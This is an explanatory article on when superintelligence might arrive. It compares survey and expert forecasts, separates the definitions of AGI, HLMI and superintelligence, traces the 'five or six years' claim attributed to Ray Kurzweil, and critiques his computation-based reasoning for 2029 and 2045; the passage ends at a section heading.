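# When will superintelligence arrive? Public and expert predictions, and the five-to-six-year estimate attributed to Ray Kurzweil

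## What exactly is being predicted?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, but people have been guessing for more than half a century when it, or some milestone on the way, will arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), collects several early polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach the intelligence of an adult human. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 5% said within ten years and 41% said never.

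Forecasts now come from AI researchers, professional forecasters, the heads of AI companies and the general public. The best-known individual forecaster is probably Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who expects human-level AI by 2029 and an event he calls the Singularity by 2045. People also say he expects superintelligence in five or six years. These are forecasts of at least three different things, and much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from mixing them up.

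### The milestones

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence are the ones usually cited. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on any hardware and might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 definition, which Müller and Bostrom quote, requires a mind whose ability "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". That excludes chess programs, even those that easily beat the world champion, and machines that only equal the best people at everything.

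Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and much vaguer target: an AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. A common one, from OpenAI's charter, refers to most economically valuable work. A stricter one requires the machine to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI as a score across ten areas of cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard; in October 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 57%. Kurzweil's own definition is among the stricter ones.

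Surveys have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in two quite different ways. Müller and Bostrom, who chose the term to avoid the associations of "AGI", meant a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, uses it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far harder to achieve. Even specialists confuse the two definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, at one point attach the "typical human" wording to ESPAI's numbers.

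The Singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, is the time when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence enormously. That requires everything above, plus very advanced technology for connecting brains to computers. Others use the word much more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but he was not referring to the event Kurzweil predicts for 2045. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes Altman's remark.

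From least to most demanding, the terms run roughly like this:

| Term | What has to happen | Standard of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | A machine can do most professions | A typical human |
| AGI, common versions | A machine can do most or all cognitive work | People in general, or skilled professionals |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers |
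| Superintelligence | A machine greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work | The best humans |
| The Singularity | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence | Humanity before the merger |

The order isn't strict. ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers "every task", including bricklaying, so a machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still not qualify as HLMI if bricklaying robots cost more than human bricklayers.

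Two people can agree on every fact about current AI systems and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar games without instructions. Someone who had defined AGI as passing those two tests would say it arrived in 2026. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including a later version of Astra, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Someone who defines AGI as doing the job of an ordinary office employee might therefore reasonably predict 2029.

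A further gap opens between what a machine can do and what it has changed. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from measurable effects on the economy or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both turn out right. How long the gap will be is itself disputed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. (Having users is not the same as having raised productivity, of course, so the second example settles less than it seems to.)

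Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The wording of the question sometimes seems to affect the answers too. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Wording probably explains much of that 69-year difference, since machines that beat workers at every task would seem to be most of the way to automating every job.

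### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Forecasters call these predictions "timelines", and a proper timeline spreads probability over many years. A curve F(y) can show this, where F(y) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of year y. The curve starts near zero and climbs, but it need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may allow some chance that the milestone never arrives. The 10%, median and 90% dates are the years when F(y) reaches 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

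In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire asking for these dates to about 550 people and got 170 replies. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median answers for HLMI, as they defined it, were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

Those three numbers can be read as the forecast of one imaginary person. This person sees a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2022 and 2040, or a little over 2% a year, and another 40% chance that it arrives in the following 35 years, or a little over 1% a year. The chance that it arrives in 2040 is therefore between 1% and 2%. The headline "Expert predicts human-level AI in 2040" would be misleading, because this person thinks it almost certainly won't arrive in that particular year. The median means only that this person considers arrival by 2040 as likely as arrival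 later or never.

A forecaster's median also moves later as years pass without HLMI. Suppose our imaginary forecaster, who had put 10% on HLMI arriving by 2022, saw that year pass without it and learned nothing else. The remaining 90% must be rescaled to 100%, so the new median falls where the old curve reached 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, which is about 2044. A forecaster whose median slips by a few years each decade may therefore be consistent, and keeping it fixed amounts to becoming more optimistic about the pace of progress.

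A group's median is different from an individual forecaster's median. If five forecasters' own median dates are 2028, 2029, 2040, 2080 and 2100, the group's median is 2040, which matches only one of them. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median answer for the 50% date was 2040, but the average was 2081 because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and some chose very late ones. Others ticked "never" (4% for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date). Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both the medians and the averages. Counting them as later than any year would have left the medians unchanged or made them later.

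The median also depends on who replies. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from participants at two conferences devoted to AGI, most of them committed to building it, and their median was 2040. The other three groups (philosophers and theorists of AI, Greek AI researchers, and the field's most-cited authors) had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The pooled median of 2040 reflects the AGI enthusiasts' answers, and would probably have been closer to 2050 with a different mix of respondents.

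### "In five years" needs a starting year

A relative date is useless without the year it was given. "Five or six years away" means 2029 or 2030 if said in 2024, but 2031 or 2032 if said in December 2026. In a paper written in 1997 and published in 1998, Bostrom made the case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", or roughly 2033 at the latest. A reader who saw that phrase today without its date would be off by a hundred years.

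The problem is worse for AI than for most subjects because forecasters often keep predicting the same number of years ahead. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" regardless of when people make them. That would have meant 1998 for a prediction made in 1973, and 2037 for one made in 2012. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern with a horizon of 15 to 25 years, but warn that the evidence for it comes from a small set of predictions. Quoting only the number of years makes a forecast look unchanged even when the predicted date has moved by decades.

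Publication dates can mislead in the same way, because the year that matters is the one in which people answered. Müller and Bostrom's figures appeared in a 2016 book, three years after the last reply, and ESPAI's 2023 answers came out in a journal in October 2025.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Many of the shorter forecasts rely on one measurement, the time horizon. The evaluation nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then estimates the length of task at which a given AI would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls that length the AI's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them, which is usually much less. A given time horizon doesn't necessarily mean the AI can do any job of that length, since METR's tasks are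 self-contained and most real work is messier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length, known as the time horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and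 its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AI is also speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities there advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that everyday research looks nothing like the benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

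## Did Kurzweil say that superintelligence is five or six years away?

Kurzweil probably didn't say this. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999 and the Singularity by 2045 since 2005, and no statement has turned up in which he puts superintelligence five or six years away. He gives a lot of interviews, so one may exist. In a Guardian interview in June 2024, he said that his "five-year-out estimate" for AGI was conservative. The claim about superintelligence most likely comes from that remark, or from similar ones in 2023 and 2024. If so, anyone who repeats it today is confusing AGI with superintelligence and counting the years from today instead of from when he spoke.

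### What he has dated since 1999

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Turing left the exact rules open, so Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, wrote their own, which make the test much harder than most versions. Kurzweil thinks passing a valid test requires human-level command of language and common sense. In later talks, he describes the 1999 prediction as one about human-level intelligence or AGI, treating either as the same milestone as passing the test.

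Kurzweil gave a date for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In *A singularity q + a*, a question-and-answer text about that book, Kurzweil (2005) expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and set the Singularity at 2045. Machines would first match human intelligence, then "soar past it" and merge with people, but he called all of this "just the precursor". The Singularity itself would come when machines were redesigning themselves so fast that people without enhancements couldn't follow. In the 2024 book, the Singularity is the merger itself, and the date is still 2045.

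He kept to 2029 in the years between the two books. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, the host asked whether he still expected the Singularity in 2045, and he brought up 2029 as the key year because computers would then pass the Turing test. In a talk from about 2023, which the Lifeboat Foundation advertised, he again predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. By the time the second book appeared, other people's forecasts had become so much earlier that 2029 no longer looked bold. Kurzweil notes in the book that the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus had at one point come down to 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

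Kurzweil seemed to waver once, in June 2024. In a Wired interview quoted by Mind Matters (2024), he said that ChatGPT's poetry was not as good as that of the best human poets, and that he wasn't sure AI would reach that level by 2029, but that if it didn't, it would by 2032. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took this to be a later date for AGI. Kurzweil emailed him on 22 June to object. Marcus (2024), in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, admitted the mistake and printed the email, in which Kurzweil keeps his AGI prediction at 2029 and explains that writing like the best poets is "a higher bar".

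The Guardian interview followed a week later; Currier, a blogger on copyright, lists it under 29 June 2024. In the passage that ZME Science reproduces, Kurzweil again predicts that both human-level intelligence and AGI will arrive in 2029. He adds that "my five-year-out estimate is actually conservative", because Elon Musk had recently said two years.

His later statements, several of which are transcribed in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, keep the same dates. In October 2024 Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, asked on a podcast whether he still believed in 2029, and he said yes. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that AGI would be here by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he now called the second date conservative too. *The Singularity Countdown*, the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a January 2026 podcast, gives 2029 for human-level AI and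 2045 for the merger. Two press reports from later in 2026 also say he stands by both dates. They are *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, published on the Hungarian site itmania.hu on 24 September, and Orf (2026), *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November. The second headline, "People will reach the singularity within 19 years", counts from 2026 to 2045.

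### How 2029 became "five or six years"

The same subtraction works for AGI. Because Kurzweil's dates stay where they are, the number of years to each one shrinks every year:

| Year of the statement | Years to 2029 (AGI) | Years to 2045 (Singularity) | What "in five or six years" would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 24 | 40 | 2010 or 2011 |
| 2023 | 6 | 22 | 2028 or 2029 |
| 2024 | 5 | 21 | 2029 or 2030 |
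| 2025 | 4 | 20 | 2030 or 2031 |
| 2026 | 3 | 19 | 2031 or 2032 |

"Five or six years" gives 2029 only if someone said it in 2023 or 2024. Interest in AI was growing quickly then, after the release of ChatGPT, and Kurzweil was promoting a new book, so a lot of people would have first heard the forecast as "five or six years."

Besides the Guardian interview, the "five" appears in a 2024 radio interview with Science Friday, where Kurzweil was talking about the Turing test. The host asked whether he still predicted that a machine would pass it in 2029. Kurzweil replied that most people now expected it earlier, that Musk was saying two years, and "So I'm saying five years". He made the same comparison in a BBC Science Focus interview, *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, but gave his prediction as a date, saying that 2029 was starting to look conservative because other experts were saying two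 or three years.

The "six" is harder to trace. It may come from someone in 2023 counting the years to 2029. It could also come from rounding. Kurzweil sometimes says "by the end of the decade" instead of 2029, as he did on the October 2024 podcast, and a listener who took that to mean 2030 would have counted six years.

An early headline comes closer to the attributed claim than anything in his interviews. On 14 December 2023, ICT&health, a Dutch-based trade magazine on digital health, published "Ai smarter than humans? Only 5 years left, according to Kurzweil". The start of 2029 was then just over five years away and its end just over six, so the headline's figure fits that year. But the article is mostly a summary of the 2005 book and contains no quotation from Kurzweil about five years. It says he expects conscious AI that mimics the brain by 2030, and a world that people no longer understand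 in 2045. "Smarter than humans" was the headline writer's phrase. A reader who saw only the headline would reasonably conclude that Kurzweil had predicted superintelligence by the end of 2028.

Kurzweil's third set of dates, which is about ageing, may have added to the confusion. He predicts when people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he told the audience that diligent people would reach it by 2029, again five years away. On the podcast that October he said around 2032, and he advised people to hold on for "five, maybe 10 years" until medicine could replace failing organs. This is one of the few places where he gives a number of years instead of a calendar date, and it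 is unrelated to how intelligent machines will be.

### Does he mean superintelligence when he says AGI?

Kurzweil's demanding definition of "AGI" makes a simple misreading more likely. In the Guardian interview he defined it as a system that can do everything people can, "but to a superior level". He defined "human-level intelligence" separately, as AI as able as the most skilled people in a particular domain, and said that AGI sounds harder but is coming at the same time. A reporter who heard that AGI in this sense was five years away could easily write "superintelligence in five years" and think it a fair paraphrase.

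Equating Kurzweil's AGI with Bostrom's superintelligence is not quite fair, because Bostrom's definitions require a wide margin over the best humans, while Kurzweil's "superior" doesn't specify a margin. A machine that was very slightly better than the best lawyer, the best chemist and the best translator would be an AGI by Kurzweil's definition but not a superintelligence by Bostrom's. The distinction might not matter in practice, since one machine with the skills of every expert would probably be far more useful than any single expert, even if it beat each of them only narrowly.

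Kurzweil has come close to saying that human-level AI would already be superintelligent. In the 2005 text he described machines that match people in the skills where people still led, such as recognising patterns, and immediately called them "superintelligent computers", because they could also share knowledge and skills at electronic speed. In the 2024 book he argues similarly that a machine taking the Turing test would have to hide much of what it could do, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away. He concludes that AIs able to pass the test will have abilities "far beyond the best humans in most fields". Taken alone, that sentence would make it fair to say that he dates something very like superintelligence to 2029.

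The argument behind it is weak, though. A pocket calculator's speed would also reveal that it isn't human, so a machine's need to hide its skill at arithmetic doesn't show that it is far ahead in most fields. His other descriptions of AGI are also inconsistent. In the email to Marcus, AGI is AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", which is far short of superintelligence. He told a TWiT podcast that it means matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". By January 2026 he required expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas from them, and passing a Turing test showed only that a machine was the equal of an ordinary person. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 book, which describes a machine at that same level as far ahead of the best humans in most fields.

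Kurzweil insisted to Marcus that he had not redefined anything. But matching experts in thousands of fields is harder than matching an educated person, so by keeping the same date he has in effect made his forecast more optimistic. The forecast will also be hard to judge, because at the end of 2029 the same AI could meet the definition in the email but not the one in the podcast. Only the more demanding definitions are close enough to superintelligence to make the five-year claim even roughly right.

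Kurzweil's predictions for the years after 2029 are better evidence that he distinguishes the two. On the October 2024 podcast, Diamandis asked why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI matches every human by 2029 and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil answered that the 2030s would bring things beyond what humans can do, but that this would be rather like having more humans, which is not the Singularity. People would still have to merge with the technology. Diamandis also asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that everything changes almost at once. Kurzweil said no. He expected exponential progress, which gets very fast but has no sudden jump.

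Writers who report his views often leave this part out. After quoting the Guardian interview, ZME Science adds that in his view AGI "will quickly lead to superintelligence", though that claim is in none of the answers it quotes. Diamandis is also unclear about it, even though he heard the answer himself. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a Metatrends newsletter announcing another conversation for May 2026, he writes as if AGI and superintelligence will arrive together, and says Kurzweil calls the accelerating feedback loop of self-improving AI the Singularity. That is close to how Kurzweil used the word in 2005, but not to his account on the podcast.

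Taking 2045 as his date for superintelligence would also be wrong. The Guardian's introduction to the interview, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil*, uses "superhuman" for 2045, but it is describing people who have merged with computers. In the 2005 text, the machine intelligence created in 2045 is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A machine that far outperformed the best humans in every field would have to come long before that.

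So his forecasts imply a date between 2029 and 2045, and the 2024 book narrows this a little. In it, Kurzweil writes that the first superhuman AI is probably closer in time than the release of his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*. For someone reading in 2024, that meant within about 12 years, or by 2036. He also expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the connections between brains and computers that he predicts for the 2030s, so it can't arrive very late in that decade. The cover text of the British edition says more explicitly that AI will exceed human levels by the end of this decade and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. Publishers usually write cover text, so Kurzweil may not have chosen the word. Still, this is the closest thing to a date for superintelligence connected with his name, and it is later than the milestone he expects in 2029.

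One reading of his remarks does give five or six years from today. In the Guardian interview he allowed for "a few years of transition" after 2029 in which AI might still trail the best people at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or finding deep new philosophical ideas. He had told Wired that AI would catch up with the greatest poets by 2032 at the latest. If AI overtakes the best humans at the last few skills in about 2032, that is six years from December 2026. But his prediction was about catching up with the greatest poets, and by then AI might be only slightly better than they are.

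Perhaps Kurzweil gives no separate date for superintelligence because he doesn't expect it to be a separate thing. When Diamandis brought up "digital super intelligence", Kurzweil replied that it was "going to be within us". Someone who says today that Kurzweil expects it in 2031 or 2032 may be guessing his opinion correctly, since both years fall in the decade on the book's cover, but he hasn't given that date himself.

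## How does Kurzweil reach his dates, and does the argument hold?

Kurzweil bases both dates on the falling price of computation. He estimates how much computation a human brain performs, works out when that much will be cheap, and adds some years for software, which gives human-level AI by 2029. In his 2005 version, the Singularity follows in 2045, when the machines built in a single year will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. The price trend has held up well. But the 2029 date depends mostly on a guess about software, and the 2045 date depends on a threshold he barely justifies and on much faster growth than his later figures show.

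### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the trend the "law of accelerating returns". He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers use existing chips to design better ones, for instance. The law is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Kurzweil counts five successive kinds of computing hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expects a sixth to take over when transistors can't shrink further.

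Exponential growth is easy to underestimate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted in 1990 that anyone could finish it within fifteen years. But one ten-thousandth is only about 13 doublings from the whole, and the project finished in 2003.

In the same book he put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about a year. He expected it to get shorter, because cheaper computing attracts more research money. By the 2024 book it had become sixteen months. That fits his count of what happened in between: a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005, which is 13 or 14 doublings in roughly 18 years. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of 262,000. He was therefore too optimistic, but anyone who had taken the chip industry's plans as the limit would have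 been further off. According to Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, those plans allowed for perhaps another 100-fold increase. (John Quiggin is an Australian economist whose other objections come up below.)

The growth also shows little sign of speeding up. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil's summary of his 2024 book, gives a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 84 years, or one every eighteen months. Shortening the doubling time from eighteen months to sixteen is a slight acceleration at most.

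Other measures of computing show slower growth. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising work by Ilkka Tuomi, writes that the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years, and that the difference matters a lot for forecasts as long-range as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil plots the best price-performance any machine achieved. This is reasonable for estimating when somebody could build a human-level AI, but the best machine will always look better than the average one.

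A more general complaint is that he cherry-picks. *The Singularity Is Near* charts many things that grew exponentially, but *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that it leaves out plenty of technologies that didn't. Readers commenting on that review suggested nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and aircraft (the speed record for a crewed plane dates from 1976). This matters little for the 2029 date, which needs only the curve for computation. It is a bigger problem for 2045, because merging people with AI requires medicine and very small machines as well as computers.

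### When does $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computation?

The brain's computing power is far less certain than the price of chips. A brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) connections between its neurons, and each can carry a few hundred signals a second at most. Multiplying these gives a few times 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is a rough check, not Kurzweil's own derivation, but it is close to the 10¹⁶ he used in 2005. He thought that would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹. In the 2024 book his estimate is 10¹⁴, a hundred times lower. The same multiplication gives 10¹⁴ if a typical connection is active only about once a second.

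In 2005 a personal computer costing around $1,000 performed more than 10⁹ calculations per second. To get from there to 10¹⁶, computers had to improve ten-million-fold, which is about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, the calculation is

2005 + (23 × 1) = 2028

or, in general,

crossing year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's computation ÷ starting computation).

Kurzweil expected the doublings to accelerate, which moved the date up to 2025. He then moved it up several more years, to around 2020, because specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could supply computation more cheaply.

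The date is not very sensitive to the brain estimate because it depends on the estimate's logarithm. If the brain performs 1,000 times more computation than Kurzweil thought, computers need about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). That delays the crossing by ten years if computing power doubles every year, by a little over 13 years if it doubles every sixteen months, and by 30 years if it doubles every three years, as Tuomi estimates. Showing that Kurzweil is wrong about the brain by a factor of 1,000 therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is centuries away. But reasonable estimates of the brain's computation can easily differ by that much, so the method is too imprecise to pick out a single year.

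Kurzweil's more recent figures allow a check. He writes that a dollar now buys half a trillion calculations per second, so $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴. If that was true in 2023 and the doubling time is sixteen months, his three brain estimates give these dates:

| Calculations per second | Source of the estimate | When $1,000 buys that much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 2024 book | About 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2005 book, reproducing what the brain does | About 2029 |
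| 10¹⁹ | 2005 book, simulating every neuron in detail | About 2042 |

With the 2005 estimate of 10¹⁶, the hardware arrives in 2029, nine years later than he predicted and the same year he expects human-level AI, which would leave no time for software. The new estimate moves the hardware date back to 2020. The prediction stayed on schedule only because he lowered the estimate, though that doesn't mean he did so to save the date.

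Even 10¹⁹ may be too low. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book, points out that nobody knows whether copying the connections between neurons would be enough to simulate thought. If the chemistry inside the cells matters too, the simulation would be much harder.

The $1,000 figure is also arbitrary. It affects when ordinary people can afford such a machine, but the first human-level AI will presumably belong to someone with a much larger budget. A laboratory that can spend $1 million reaches the same computing power ten doublings earlier. Kurzweil knew this, and in 2005 he expected supercomputers to have enough power by about 2010. In the 2024 book he puts a Google Cloud A3 machine at roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, which is above even his highest figure for the brain. If his numbers are anywhere near right, hardware stopped being the obstacle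 for rich companies some time ago, and the 2029 date must depend on something else.

### Where was the software supposed to come from?

In 2005 Kurzweil agreed with his critics that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scientists would scan it in ever finer detail, work out how each region operates, and copy the principles. He believed the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions within two decades and to have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a few years before his 2029 date.

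Kurzweil's argument is weakest where it moves from data about the brain to understanding of it. Scans can double in resolution every year without anyone's understanding of the brain doubling too. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, was among those who disputed that such understanding grows exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument and finds that Kurzweil shows software progress to be "fast" in some sense, but never measures it in years or compares it with hardware progress.

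Kurzweil was also optimistic because the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, a fairly small file, so a program that can produce a mind need not be enormous. A reader commenting on the *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* finds this convincing but notes that it doesn't show how hard the program would be to write. A short program can be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

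The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which borrow a few general ideas from the brain but don't copy its regions. Kurzweil's account of their history in his 2024 book offers a reply to the software objection. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network with a single layer. Rosenblatt told him that the network failed because it had too few layers, but died in 1971 before he could test the idea. Researchers later built networks with many layers, but training them took more data and computation than anyone could afford. Between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's figures, computation per dollar increased about 2.8 billion-fold, and in the mid-2010s the old approach began to work extremely well.

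If that account is right, the objection that hardware doesn't supply software is only partly true. A neural network finds patterns in its training data that no programmer could have written down. With more computation, engineers can train a larger network on more data, so more hardware in effect produces better software, without anyone first having to understand the brain. Kurzweil himself now stresses that neural networks can solve problems their builders don't understand.

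Experience in the 2020s supports a good part of this. Large-scale training has produced systems that solve research-level mathematics problems and finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and it did so without a map of the brain. Someone who had argued in 2005 that AI would have to wait for neuroscience was wrong. (That would have included Kurzweil, to some extent.)

It is harder to tell how much cheaper computation contributed, because companies also spent far more money and researchers found better training methods. Global corporate investment in AI was $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier, though only some of that paid for computing. In a talk transcribed in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that the real gain is the hardware improvement multiplied by the software improvement. That is surely correct, but it means that the price curve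 alone cannot give the date.

The same experience counts against the idea that human-level AI arrives when a machine matches the brain's speed. Machines passed all three of his brain estimates by 2023, but none of the six models that Hong tested in 2026 met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. One reason may be that the estimates cover the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second performs about 10²³ in its first 30 years. A machine might need far more or far less than that to learn the same things, and we can't tell which from Kurzweil's argument.

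Kurzweil's general claim that more computation makes AI more capable has held up very well, but his specific calculation of the 2029 date has not. The date could still be right. Many people now expect human-level AI around then for other reasons, mainly that AI is starting to automate AI research.

### Why 2045?

The later date comes from comparing machines with all of humanity. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil didn't call this the Singularity because he did not yet consider it a "profound expansion of our intelligence". By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The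 year's new machines would then perform 10³⁵, a billion times the total for all human brains.

AI Impacts notes that this compares the wrong quantities. The human figure covers all brains in use at once, but the machine figure covers only one year's production. Kurzweil should have counted every computer still running. Correcting this makes little difference. If production doubles every year and nobody discards any computers, the total is about twice the latest year's output, so computers reach the threshold one year earlier.

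Their other objection is much more serious. They question why the turning point should come when machines are a billion times ahead rather than in the 2030s, when they draw level. A world that added the equivalent of ten billion minds every year would surely change profoundly. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic should already have happened. But that would make 2045 the latest plausible date for the Singularity rather than the expected one. On the same growth path, a threshold of 1,000 would have put it at around 2036.

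Kurzweil's 2045 date also requires computing power to grow much faster than it has. For the amount $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, it has to double 30 times in about 13 years, or roughly every five months. Even starting from 10²⁰, his most optimistic figure for the early 2030s, it has to double every eight months. He could expect this in 2005 because he thought the growth rate itself was rising, but his later data don't show that. If computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ in about 2033, as he predicted, but doesn't buy 10²⁶ until about 2073. Using the lower brain estimate from 2024 reduces the computing power needed to exceed humanity's a billion-fold, which brings that date forward to about 2064. To bring it forward to 2045, the world would also have to spend tens of thousands of times more.

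The 2024 book avoids the problem because it defines the Singularity as the merger itself, which extends people's minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. This keeps the date, but with a lower estimate of the brain's computation and a much easier test. The slower growth fits the new definition quite well. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 in 2045 buys the computation of nearly half a million brains at 10¹⁴ each, so a million would cost a little over $2,000.

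It also now depends on connecting brains to computers so that the two can think together, a technology with no long price curve behind it. The American Scholar review questions whether people could simply plug their brains into programs that process information so differently, and suggests that the result would probably be an incoherent jumble, a doubt that cheap computation doesn't resolve.

### Would that much computation transform the world?

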